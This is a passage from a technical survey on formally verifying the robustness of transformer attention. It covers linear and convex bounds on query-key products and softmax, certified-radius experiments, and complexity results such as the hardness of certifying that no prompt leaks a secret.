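In the same way, (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives the upper plane

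xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

These are the planes that Shi and colleagues use in their verifier for transformers. They prove that no other valid plane leaves less volume between itself and the surface, although another pair does equally well. Subtracting the lower plane from the upper one leaves a gap of

(u_y − l_y)(x − l_x)

The gap is zero if y is fixed, because u_y equals l_y, or if x is fixed, because x equals l_x. Products with one known factor, the only kind in a feed-forward layer, therefore cause no error.

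Now suppose x and y can each move by 0.1 in either direction. At the centre of the box the gap is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, but a score adds up many products. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 64 entries in each query and key. If every entry can move by 0.1, the 64 gaps add up to 1.28, and dividing by √64 = 8 leaves 0.16. In the worst case all d errors have the same sign, and the error in the score grows like √d even after the division by √d.

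This means that, at the original input, the planes can place each score up to 0.08 above or below its true value. If a head attends to two positions with equal scores, both true weights are 0.5, but these bounds allow anything from about 0.46 to 0.54. This error comes from the planes alone, and any real changes in the scores add to it.

The error also grows with the square of the distance that the entries can move:

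| Each entry can move by | Gap in the score | Possible weights when the true weights are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 2.56 | 0.07 to 0.93 |

By the last row, the bounds say almost nothing about where the head attends.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) explains why better planes can't reduce the gap at the centre. If a plane lies above the surface at two opposite corners of the box, its height at the centre is at least the average of the surface's heights at those corners. For the corners (l_x, l_y) and (u_x, u_y), that average is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 more than the true product at the centre. By the same argument, the other two corners force the lower plane to be at least 0.01 below the true product there, so the gap is at least 0.02 for any choice of planes.

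The choice matters away from the centre. The planes of Shi and colleagues touch the surface along the edge x = l_x but are 0.04 apart at x = u_x. The equally good pair touches the surface along the opposite edge, x = u_x. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) note that using both pairs together would give tighter bounds. But the higher of two planes is not a plane, and carrying both through every later operation would take exponential time. Their verifier uses a weighted average of the two, which is a plane, and adjusts the weights to suit the network.

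### Adding up separate worst cases

Bounding each product separately causes a further error. Let the query be (x, x) and the key (y, −y), with x and y between −0.1 and 0.1. Their scalar product is xy − xy, which is always zero. But the upper planes are 0.1x − 0.1y + 0.01 for xy and 0.1x + 0.1y + 0.01 for −xy. They add up to 0.2x + 0.02, so the verifier's upper bound is 0.04. The bound is too high because the two planes are chosen separately, so their sum doesn't reflect the fact that the products always cancel.

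Ataei shows that every verifier that bounds one operation at a time has this problem, whichever lines and planes it uses. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position, is an extreme example. It computes the variance of the vector's d entries, which is an average of d squares, and d is 768 in GPT-2 small. If the vector moves within a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, the squares of all the changes add up to at most ρ². But the square of almost any single entry's change, considered alone, could be nearly ρ². A verifier that bounds the squares one by one therefore overestimates the quadratic part of the change in the variance by a factor of 767.

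Ataei also measured how letting the query move affects the bounds, using all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts, at a position that attends to five tokens. When each token's vector could move by 0.2% of its length and the query stayed fixed, CROWN overestimated the worst output by a median of 2% of the output's true range. When the query could also move, the figure was 18.6%. For movements of 1%, the two figures were 11% and 217%. Part of the increase occurs because the scores themselves vary more than twice as much when the query moves. But a method that bounds all of a head's products jointly reduced the 18.6% to 1.9%, so most of that error came from bounding the operations separately.

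### Exact answers need quadratic constraints

Fixing every ReLU's binary switch variable reduces the problem to a linear program in a ReLU network, but in a transformer the problem remains nonlinear because it still contains products of queries and keys.

A mixed-integer linear program can approximate attention as closely as we like if we keep adding binary variables, but it can't represent attention exactly, because no finite number of flat pieces makes up the surface z = xy. For a ReLU, splitting the input range at zero removes the error, because the function is a straight line on each side. For a product, halving the ranges of both x and y gives four smaller boxes, and the gap at the centre of each falls from 0.02 to 0.005. Halving both ranges again divides the gap by four each time, but it never reaches zero.

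Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) show in *Are Transformers More Robust?* that the products cause this problem even without softmax. They replace softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights add up to one. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so switches can handle its kinks. They also remove the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation. The products between queries and keys and between weights and values remain, so the result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, in which constraints may multiply two unknowns. Liao and colleagues used it to find the smallest perturbation that changes the output of a network that warns drivers who are about to leave their lane. Sparsemax transformers tended to be less robust than feed-forward networks of similar size,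 but generally more accurate.

The products are also a source of NP-hardness. Ataei proves that finding the worst output of a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if both can move within boxes and one supplies the query. In this proof, the values are constants and one of the two scores is fixed at zero. Softmax then only turns a higher score into a higher weight, so the hardness must come from the product of query and key. If the query is fixed, each score is a linear function of its token, and a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the worst output to any desired accuracy.

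### Every position depends on every other

In the feed-forward part of a transformer, the output at each position depends only on the input at that position, so substituting backwards through it takes one matrix of coefficients per position. In an attention layer, the output at each position depends on the inputs at all n positions, which Shi and colleagues call cross-position dependency. Substituting backwards then takes n matrices per position, or n² in total.

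For a text of 32 words with vectors of 256 entries, an attention layer needs 1,024 matrices of 256 × 256, or about 67 million coefficients, for each set of bounds. A feed-forward step with vectors of the same size needs about 2 million. Each sub-layer (a single step such as a weighted sum or an activation function) needs its own backward substitution through all the earlier ones, so a transformer with m sub-layers needs on the order of m²n² matrices for a text of n words.

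Shi and colleagues reduce this number by working forwards inside the attention layers. They first write linear bounds on the queries, keys and values in terms of the input words that may change. The planes for xy turn these into bounds on the scores. Straight lines above and below the exponential and the reciprocal then give bounds on the attention weights, and the planes for xy combine these with the bounds on the values. At the end of the layer, the verifier has linear bounds on every output in terms of those words alone. If only one word can change, each position needs one matrix for each set of bounds, however long the text is.

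In the feed-forward parts, the verifier still substitutes backwards, position by position, but only as far as the most recent attention layer. There it inserts the forward bounds it has already computed, which are expressed directly in terms of the input. This reduces the number of matrices from the order of m²n² to m²n, assuming that few words can change. If all n words can change, the forward bounds again need n matrices at each position.

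Working forwards everywhere would be faster still, but the bounds would be looser. Suppose a unit computes g = ReLU(s) with s between −1 and 1, two further units each pass g on unchanged, and the output subtracts one from the other, so it is always zero. Backward substitution gives exactly zero, because the coefficients of g are 1 and −1 and cancel. A forward computation first bounds each copy of g between 0 and ½(s + 1), then subtracts the lower bound of one copy from the upper bound of the other, which gives an upper bound of 1 on the output. In general, backward substitution lets positive and negative weights cancel before the verifier computes a bound, whereas the errors in a forward computation add up regardless of sign.

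Shi and colleagues compared the three schemes on small transformers that classify Yelp reviews. They measured how far one word's vector could move, in Euclidean distance, before the verifier could no longer guarantee the label. The fully forward scheme certified an average distance of 0.599 in 12 seconds, the fully backward scheme 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the combination 0.946 in 26 seconds. Using forward steps inside attention therefore lost almost no precision here, and the combined scheme was more than five times as fast as the fully backward one.

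### The first certified transformers

For their main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained transformers to label text as positive or negative, using Yelp reviews and sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The networks had one to three layers with four heads each, and hidden sizes of 256 in the attention layers and 512 in the feed-forward layers. They classified about 91.5% of the Yelp test examples correctly and 83% to 84% of those from SST. Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because no available method could verify them tightly.

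They tested ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words for each network. They let one word at a time move within a ball in each sentence and searched for the largest radius that the verifier could certify. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The true safe radius can't be larger than this distance. The table gives averages for Euclidean balls.

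| Reviews | Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Intervals are useless here even for a single layer. With one layer, the linear bounds certify a radius of about half the distance to the nearest label-changing word for the Yelp network and about two thirds for the SST network. With three layers, the certified radius is only 7% of that distance for Yelp and 29% for SST. The bounds could be tighter than these fractions suggest, because the true safe radius may be smaller than the distance to the nearest label-changing word if a closer vector that corresponds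 to no word also changes the label.

Shi and colleagues also made these networks easier to verify by removing the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation. The standard deviation is computed from squares, and the linear lower bound on a square is zero whenever the number being squared could be zero. If this happens for many entries, the verifier can't rule out a tiny standard deviation, and dividing by it could produce a huge result. The one-layer Yelp network's certified radius was about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word with the division and 48% without it. Accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.5%.

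The certified radii also show which words a network relies on, since a small radius suggests the network is sensitive to that word. SST has human ratings of how positive or negative each word is, from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). In 100 sentences, the words with the smallest certified radius relative to the length of their vector were on average 0.57 points away from neutral, and those with the largest were 0.01 points away. When Shi and colleagues ranked the words by the gradient, which measures the effect of very small changes, the averages were 0.47 and 0.40. The certified radius was especially good at finding unimportant words, which were mostly full stops and words like "the".

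### More layers and more words

The two main difficulties, products and links between positions, make each other worse as depth increases. Suppose one word in a 16-word sentence can change. In the first attention layer, only the vectors at that position are unknown. Of the 256 scores, 255 have at least one known factor, and the planes bound them without error. Only the score of the changed position with itself multiplies two unknowns. After this layer, every position depends on the changed word, so all 256 scores in the second layer multiply two unknowns.

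The errors from the first layer also widen the ranges that enter the second. Since the gap between the planes grows with the product of the two ranges, doubling both quadruples the error, and the wider ranges then pass to the third layer. This would explain why the certified radius for Yelp falls from 0.483 with one layer to 0.072 with three, while the distance to the nearest label-changing word stays near 1. The experiment can't rule out that the deeper networks are also actually more fragile in directions that don't lead to any word.

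The results of Liu and colleagues support the explanation that the bounds are too loose. They verified the same networks with the planes of Shi and colleagues and with their own adjustable planes, so any difference in certified radius comes from the bounds. The radii were similar for one-layer networks, but for six-layer networks they were up to 3.6 times as large with the adjustable planes. A slightly better plane makes little difference within one layer, but it narrows the ranges that enter the next, and the gain grows with each layer.

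Attention scores also become harder to bound as more words can change, because if t words can change, t² scores in the first attention layer are products of two unknowns. Shi and colleagues repeated their experiment with two words changing at once, in sentences of at most 16 words. The average certified radius for Yelp was 0.290 with one layer, 0.078 with two and 0.035 with three, and for SST it was 0.229, 0.149 and 0.083. These radii are roughly half to three fifths of those for a single word.

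Part of this drop is a real loss of robustness, because perturbing two words can change the output more than perturbing one. Even if the output were linear in the inputs, a second word with the same influence as the first would halve the true safe radius. Shi and colleagues had no reference distance for their two-word results, because trying every pair of replacement words would have taken too long. The experiment therefore can't separate the real loss of robustness from the extra error in the bounds.

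## Why is softmax hard to handle?

The exponential in softmax complicates exact verification just as it does in sigmoid networks, because softmax over two scores is a sigmoid. For approximate verifiers, the difficulty is instead that each weight depends on all the scores. Treating softmax as a chain of simpler steps ignores part of this dependence, and much recent progress has come from restoring it.

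### Two scores make a sigmoid

Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores a and b. To simplify the first weight, divide the top and bottom by exp(a):

w₁ = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b)

The second weight is σ(b − a), so a head with values 1 and 0 computes the same function as a sigmoid unit. No known algorithm is guaranteed to answer every exact verification question about sigmoid networks. Isac and colleagues link this gap to Tarski's exponential function problem, but only for networks that also contain the unusual function NLReLU. They don't discuss attention, so what follows is an inference from their result.

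It is simple to show one direction, that an algorithm for Tarski's problem could verify any transformer with softmax attention, ReLU layers, rational weights and a fixed number of positions. For each score sⱼ, we introduce an unknown eⱼ = exp(sⱼ) and require the attention weight wⱼ to satisfy wⱼ · (e₁ + … + eₙ) = eⱼ. Tarski's statements may contain products, so they can also describe the scores and the weighted sum of the values.

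For the other direction, take a head with scores z and 0 and values v and −p. Its output is

(v · exp(z) − p) / (exp(z) + 1)

If the output condition requires this to be 0, then p = v · exp(z). Setting v = 1 gives the exponential function. To multiply v by a positive number x, we use one head to force x = exp(z) and another to force p = v · exp(z), so p = xv. We can write a factor that may be negative as the difference of two positive numbers. One attention layer with two positions and enough heads can therefore express every "there is" statement about sums, products and exponentials. Isac and colleagues' last step, the theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie, then applies unchanged. If this reasoning is right, exact verification of softmax attention is equivalent to Tarski's problem even without NLReLU.

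The construction can also encode constraints such as u · v = 1, so exact verification would be ∃ℝ-hard regardless of the answer to Tarski's question. *Iterated Narrow Networks* reports the same hardness for activation functions from which one can define the exponential on some interval, including the Gaussian and arctan.

A single attention layer is harder to handle than a single layer of sigmoid units. Ivanov and colleagues could handle the sigmoid layer by replacing each input x with a power of exp(x). This replacement doesn't remove the exponential in an attention head, because the same input can appear both inside it, through a score, and outside it, through a value.

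### Weights that are not fractions

If all the scores are rational, the weights are irrational unless the scores are all equal. To see why, write the scores as fractions with a common denominator D and let t = exp(1/D). Every exp(sⱼ − s₁) is then a whole power of t, possibly a negative one, and

1/w₁ = 1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(sₙ − s₁)

is a sum of such powers. If w₁ were rational, t would solve a polynomial equation with rational coefficients. The terms are all positive, so they can't cancel, and the equation is trivial only if every score equals s₁. But t can't solve such an equation, because e = tᴰ would then solve one too, and Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental, as *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) recalls.

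Conversely, a rational weight can require irrational scores, which is a problem for witnesses. For one of two positions to get a weight of exactly ¾, their scores must differ by ln 3, which is irrational, so no list of fractions can be an exact witness. As with √2 and squaring units, the problem disappears if the weight may differ slightly from ¾. For example, a score difference of 1.1 gives a weight of about 0.7503.

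Softmax is well behaved if small errors are allowed. Ataei proves that if no score changes by more than δ, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most δ, however many positions there are. Rounding the scores to ten decimal places therefore barely affects the weights.

### Bounding softmax step by step

Shi and colleagues bound softmax in four steps: the exponential of each score, the sum of the exponentials, the reciprocal of the sum, and the product of that reciprocal with one exponential. Suppose a head has three scores, with s₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other two between −0.5 and 0.5. Computing with intervals gives these ranges for the first weight:

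| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| exp(s₁) | 1.649 | 4.482 |
| Sum of the three exponentials | 2.862 | 7.779 |
| Reciprocal of the sum | 0.129 | 0.349 |
| exp(s₁) times the reciprocal | 0.212 | 1.566 |
| True weight | 0.333 | 0.787 |

The bounds in the first three rows are exact. All the looseness comes from the product, which pairs the largest exp(s₁) with the smallest sum, even though exp(s₁) is part of that sum. The resulting upper bound is 1.566, but a softmax weight can't exceed 1.

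*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) avoids this product by using the form

w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + exp(s₃ − s₁))

Both differences lie between −2 and 0, and interval arithmetic now gives the weight's exact range, 0.333 to 0.787. But an interval doesn't record how the weight depends on the network's inputs, so verifiers tend to use linear bounds instead. Bounding the exponential and the reciprocal this way loses precision as well.

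At the middle of the ranges, the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the true weight is 0.576. A lower bound on the weight requires an upper bound on the sum, so the verifier replaces each exponential with its chord, the straight line between the two ends of the curve. At a difference of −1, the chord is at 0.568 while the true exponential is 0.368, so the bound on the sum is 2.135 instead of 1.736. The reciprocal of 2.135 is 0.468, so the chords put the bound 0.108 below the true weight. The verifier also replaces the reciprocal with a tangent line, which lowers the bound by another 0.025, to 0.443.

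For an upper bound on the weight, the verifier bounds each exponential from below with a tangent. The tangents are exact in the middle of the range but fall to zero at the end, so the verifier can only guarantee that the sum is at least 1, although its true minimum is 1.271. A chord above the reciprocal from 1 to 3 then gives an upper bound of 0.755 on the weight. With the true minimum, the bound would have been 0.665. Here the approximations of the exponentials and the reciprocal each loosen the bound by about 0.09, while the addition adds no error because it is linear.

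### Weights that don't add up to one

The exact ranges of the individual weights also leave out the constraint that the weights sum to 1. In the example, the first weight lies between 0.333 and 0.787, and each of the other two lies between 0.090 and 0.422. If the verifier treats the three ranges as independent, the weights can add up to anything from 0.51 to 1.63. Suppose all three positions have the value 10. The head then outputs 10 for any scores, but the independent ranges allow outputs from 5.1 to 16.3.

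Ataei shows that this excess depends on the width of the score ranges, not on the number of positions. If every range has width at most Δ, the highest possible weights add up to at most exp(Δ), which is about 1.105 for Δ = 0.1.

The condition that the weights sum to one is linear, so a verifier can add it as a constraint. According to *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023), *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* includes this constraint, while Shi and colleagues do not.

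### Curved bounds

Wei and colleagues also allow curved bounds, but require the lower bound to be convex and the upper bound to be concave. The points between the two then form a convex set, over which standard solvers can find the best value efficiently. A function that is already convex or concave can serve as one of its own bounds, so only the other bound needs a straight line.

Let m and M be the lowest and highest possible values of w₁, and let

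D = 1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(sₙ − s₁)

so that w₁ = 1/D. Let C be the same sum with a chord in place of each exponential. The first pair of bounds keeps the split into exponentials and a reciprocal:

1/C ≤ w₁ ≤ m + M − mMD

The lower bound approximates the exponentials but keeps the reciprocal exact. The upper bound keeps the exponentials exact and replaces the reciprocal with its chord between the true endpoints m and M. The step-by-step linear bounds approximate both the exponentials and the reciprocal, from above and below.

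The second pair starts from the logarithm of the weight, ln w₁ = −ln D. This is a concave function of the scores, so an upper bound can use it as it is. The only approximation is a chord that replaces the exponential when converting the logarithm back into a weight:

w₁ ≤ m + (M − m) · (−ln D − ln m) / (ln M − ln m)

This is always at least as tight as the first upper bound, because 1/D is closer to a straight line when plotted against ln D than against D. The matching lower bound is

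exp(s₁) / C′ ≤ w₁

where C′ is the sum of the chords above exp(s₁), …, exp(sₙ). Each chord now covers the range of a single score, with width 1 in the example, whereas the differences in C have ranges of width 2.

In the middle of the three-score example, where the true weight is 0.576, the bounds are:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constants m and M | 0.333 | 0.787 |
| Linear, step by step | 0.443 | 0.755 |
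| Exponential and reciprocal | 0.468 | 0.665 |
| Logarithm | 0.511 | 0.622 |

The logarithmic bounds leave a gap about a third as large as the linear ones do. But for more than two scores, the logarithmic lower bound isn't always better than the exponential-reciprocal one. Its chords are looser when one weight dominates, so Wei and colleagues add a shifted version that first subtracts the score with the largest midpoint from all the others. In their tests on random scores, the shifted version was better when the largest weight averaged about 0.9 or more, and the plain version was better below about 0.8.

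CROWN and similar verifiers need linear bounds, and any plane tangent to a convex lower bound or a concave upper bound gives a valid one. Wei and colleagues therefore compose the curved bounds first and take one tangent plane at the end, which avoids adding an error at every step. They tested this with 500 images on three attention networks that classify handwritten digits, and also on a transformer that classifies film reviews with 74% accuracy. The perturbation is measured in brightness levels out of 256 for images, and as the largest change in any entry of the word vectors for reviews. The table gives the percentage of examples verified.

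| Network | Perturbation | Linear | Exponential and reciprocal | Logarithm | Shifted logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 4 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Digits, small | 6 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Digits, medium | 4 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Digits, medium | 6 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Digits, large | 4 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Digits, large | 6 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
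| Reviews | 0.04 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Reviews | 0.10 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| Reviews | 0.16 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

The new bounds verified four times as many images for the medium digit network at the larger perturbation. They made little difference for the reviews, perhaps because most of the error in the review network came from other operations.

Using the curved bounds directly is slower because it requires a convex solver. Wei and colleagues used them to bound the uncertainty estimates of groups of five classifiers that recognize digits, where softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. With a general-purpose solver, the time per image rose from 11 to about 92 seconds, and the bounds tightened by only a few per cent.

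### The best bound from score ranges

Later methods move further from the step-by-step approach. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general way to choose linear bounds for transformers and reports certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of Shi and colleagues' method, at similar running times. With only two scores, softmax is a sigmoid, and *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) gives adjustable linear bounds that are as tight as possible for a single unit.

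A verifier usually needs only the head's output, c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ, rather than the individual weights. The c's are fixed or already bounded from below. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of this sum when each score can vary independently within its range. The output is a weighted average of the c's, so raising a score moves the output towards that position's c. The output is therefore smallest when every position with a c below the final average has its highest possible score and every position with a c above it has its lowest. After sorting the positions by c, we only need to try n + 1 cut-offs instead of all 2ⁿ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

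Suppose the three positions in the example have c-values 3, 1 and 0. The four candidates give outputs of 1.940, 1.422, 1.333 and 1.940, so the minimum is 1.333. Using a separate lower bound for each weight would give only 3 × 0.333 + 0.090 = 1.090. Requiring the weights to sum to one raises this to 1.244, which is still too low because the ranges of the weights allow combinations that softmax can't produce.

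On random score ranges with 4 to 128 scores, the exact method always gave tighter bounds on average than the logarithmic bounds of Wei and colleagues, and it was 3 to 24 times as fast. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built it into a CROWN-style verifier for small attention networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1. When every pixel could change by 0.03, CROWN verified 20.3% of the correctly classified images cut into 16 patches, and the new verifier verified 77.8%. With 49 patches, the share rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

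No valid method can improve on this exact minimum using only the score ranges and the c's. It would need other information, such as how a token's score and value change together. Ataei constructs a head in which a token's score rises exactly when its value falls. For example, suppose the score goes from −0.1 to 0.1 while the value goes from 1.1 to 0.9, and the other position has score 0 and value 0. The output then varies between 0.472 and 0.523. A verifier that bounds score and value separately combines the highest score with the highest value and gets an upper bound of 0.577. This exceeds the true maximum by about as much as the output actually varies, and that stays true however small the changes in score and value become.

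Ataei's joint method, which tightened the bounds on GPT-2 small, reduces this excess by tracking the products of weights and token changes. Like the logarithmic bound of Wei and colleagues, it uses the exponential itself as one bound and a chord as the other. If the logarithm of a weight can vary by r, the chord is off by at most r²/8 times the largest possible weight, or 0.5% of that weight for r = 0.2. The total error therefore shrinks with the square of the perturbation. Solving the resulting optimisation problem takes more computation than a single pass of linear bounds.

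### Hard attention

Some theoretical work replaces softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. It is a limiting case of softmax. As *A Convex Relaxation Approach to Generalization Analysis for Parallel Positively Homogeneous Networks* (2024) notes, multiplying all the scores by an ever larger number makes softmax approach this rule. Scores of 1 and 0 give the first position a weight of only 0.73, but scores of 10 and 0 give it 0.99995. (If several positions tie for the highest score, hard attention needs a rule, such as taking the first one or averaging over them.)

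A verifier can sometimes show that replacing softmax with hard attention is harmless. If one of 1,000 positions outscores every other by at least 20 for all allowed inputs, Ataei's bound implies that the softmax weights differ from the hard attention weights by at most about 0.000004 in total. With a lead of 10, the bound is 0.087, which may be too large.

Hard attention removes the exponential, and with it the transcendental numbers and the connection to Tarski's exponential function problem. The verifier still has to determine which position has the highest score. If sⱼ ≥ sₖ for every other position k, the output is vⱼ. When the query is fixed and the keys depend linearly on the inputs, these conditions are linear inequalities, so the choice of position resembles the on/off state of a ReLU, but with n options instead of two. When the query varies too, the inequalities contain products of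 unknowns. For a text of 32 positions, a single head has 32 options at each position, which gives 32³² combinations, or roughly 10⁴⁸.

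## Does attention make verification hard when the input length is fixed?

Trying every combination is infeasible when there are as many as 32³², but a better algorithm might not need to, so proving that verification is hard requires a reduction from a known hard problem. The feed-forward layers in transformers make such a reduction easy, but the case of attention alone is less obvious. For texts of a fixed length, one head followed by a weighted sum is easy to verify, but the problem becomes coNP-complete with two heads in one layer or two layers with one head each.

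### What the feed-forward layers contribute

Reachability is NP-hard for ReLU transformers, even with a single position, because they include ordinary ReLU networks as a special case. If a head's value matrix V is zero, its output is zero whatever the attention scores are. A transformer adds each head's output to the vector already at that position, so if V = 0 in every head, the vector reaches the next feed-forward layer unchanged. Sälzer and Lange proved that one hidden layer is enough to make reachability NP-hard for ReLU networks, and a transformer's feed-forward layer has one.

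Verification stays hard with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by a positive number that depends on the input. The networks that Froese and colleagues prove hard to verify have no biases, so dividing their input by a positive number divides their output by the same number and doesn't change its sign. If the input condition also requires every entry to appear a second time with the opposite sign, the mean is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. Deciding whether the output can be positive is then as hard as before.

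This argument needs an input vector whose entries can vary independently. It fails for texts over a fixed vocabulary, because without attention the output at each position depends only on the token there, and we can check the tokens one at a time. Adding a single attention head with equal scores makes verification hard again. If the vector at position i holds a bit in its i-th entry (a small feed-forward layer can put it there), the head averages the n vectors, and the result contains all n bits, each divided by n. The next feed-forward layer multiplies by n and evaluates a 3SAT formula with the usual gadgets. Since the head only collects the bits and the ReLUs evaluate the formula, we have to remove the feed-forward layer after the head to learn whether attention itself is hard to verify.

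### One head

Feng and Stiller (2026) study networks of this kind in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They ask whether one can prove that no prompt makes a language model reveal a secret. In the simplest case, the text starts with a fixed token, the anchor, continues with N tokens that can each be 0 or 1, and ends with a fixed token that supplies the query. The heads' outputs go directly into a weighted sum with a constant β. If the result f is positive, the network leaks. The network's parameters are given as part of the problem.

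A text that causes a leak is a short certificate, since anyone can confirm the leak by running the network on it. Deciding whether a leak exists is therefore in NP, and deciding whether there is none is in coNP. Feng and Stiller assume that the attention weights are fractions, which a program obtains by rounding the exponentials. This assumption avoids the difficulty with exact softmax and Tarski's problem.

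Because the query is fixed, the exponential of the score at position i depends only on the token there. Call it bᵢ, and let vᵢ be the value's contribution to the weighted sum. A network with one head then computes

f = β + A/B, with A = b₀v₀ + … + b_N v_N and B = b₀ + … + b_N

Since B is positive, we can multiply by it without changing the sign. So f is positive exactly when A + βB is, and

A + βB = b₀(v₀ + β) + … + b_N(v_N + β)

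Each term depends on one token, so we can maximize the sum by choosing the better token at each position separately.

Here is an example with three free tokens and β = −½, so that the network leaks if the weighted average of the values is above ½:

| Position | Token | b | v | b(v − ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | fixed | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
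| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The best choices are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 0.25 with the anchor, so the text 101 leaks. Computing the weighted average of its values directly confirms this, giving 3.75/7, or about 0.536. None of the other seven texts leaks. Picking the token with the highest value at each position would give 011, whose average is only 2.5/6, or about 0.417. With 1,000 free tokens, finding the best choices takes 2,000 products, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts.

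The method also works if only some texts are allowed, as long as a finite automaton can recognise them. Such an automaton reads the text from left to right and is always in one of finitely many states. For example, forbidding two 1s in a row only requires the state to record the previous token. The algorithm keeps the best total so far for each state. If the last token can vary too, we repeat the whole calculation for each candidate. Ataei uses this to handle lists of synonyms at every position, including the one that supplies the query.

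The single output inequality matters. With three possible output tokens, the readout can be designed so that one of them wins only when the head's output lies between two bounds. Feng and Stiller note that verification is then already hard with one head. If all the weights are equal, the head adds up numbers that the tokens select, and deciding whether the total can fall in a narrow interval amounts to deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a given target. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

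### Two heads and the PARTITION problem

With two heads, f = β + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂. Multiplying by both denominators gives

βB₁B₂ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁

These are products of sums, so multiplying them out produces a term for every pair of positions. The best token at one position now depends on the tokens at other positions.

Feng and Stiller use this to encode PARTITION, the NP-complete problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Let the numbers be w₁, …, w_N with an even total W. Token i is 1 if wᵢ goes into the first group, and ν is that group's share of the total, so an equal split has ν = ½.

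In the first head, position i has weight wᵢ/W for the token 0 and twice that for the token 1, so these weights add up to 1 + ν. The second head swaps the two tokens, and its weights add up to 2 − ν. All these positions have value 0. The anchor has value −1 and a weight q just below 1. With β = 4/5, the network computes

f = 4/5 − q/(q + 1 + ν) − q/(q + 2 − ν)

If q = 1, the two denominators are 2 + ν and 3 − ν, which add up to 5. When two positive numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when the numbers are equal. Here that minimum is 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 4/5, so f is 0 for an even split and negative for every other split. Lowering q to 1 − 1/(8W²) raises f just enough to make it positive for an even split while keeping it negative for the others.

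For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the even split puts 3 on one side and gives f ≈ 0.0017. The next best split puts 2 on one side and gives f ≈ −0.0019. The network can leak exactly when an even split exists. Deciding whether a network with two heads can leak is therefore NP-complete, and verifying that it can't is coNP-complete.

### How much the margin matters

In the example, the decision depends on the third decimal place of f. In general, Feng and Stiller guarantee a margin of only 1/(20W²), where W is the sum of the numbers. If W is 10²⁰, that is 5 × 10⁻⁴². The numbers have to be huge for the problem to be hard, because PARTITION is easy for small ones. We can go through the list and record every sum that some selection of the numbers reaches.

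A tolerance therefore removes this kind of hardness. Suppose we know that either some text gives f ≥ γ or every text gives f ≤ −γ, and that the values lie between −1 and 1. For any fixed number of heads, Feng and Stiller give an algorithm that decides which case holds in time polynomial in the length of the question and 1/γ. Roughly, the algorithm rounds the sums A and B of every head and tracks the combinations that some text can reach. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of heads. If each sum has 1,000 rounded values, two heads have up to 10¹² combinations, and every further head multiplies that number by a million.

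When the number of heads can grow, the problem is hard even with a reasonable margin. The reduction now starts from MAX-CUT, which asks whether we can divide the points of a graph into two groups so that at least K edges run between them. Each point gets a token, 0 or 1, for its group. An edge between u and v is cut when exactly one of its tokens is 1, which means that z = xᵤ + xᵥ equals 1. One head can't detect this, because a ratio of two linear functions of z either only rises or only falls. Two heads can:

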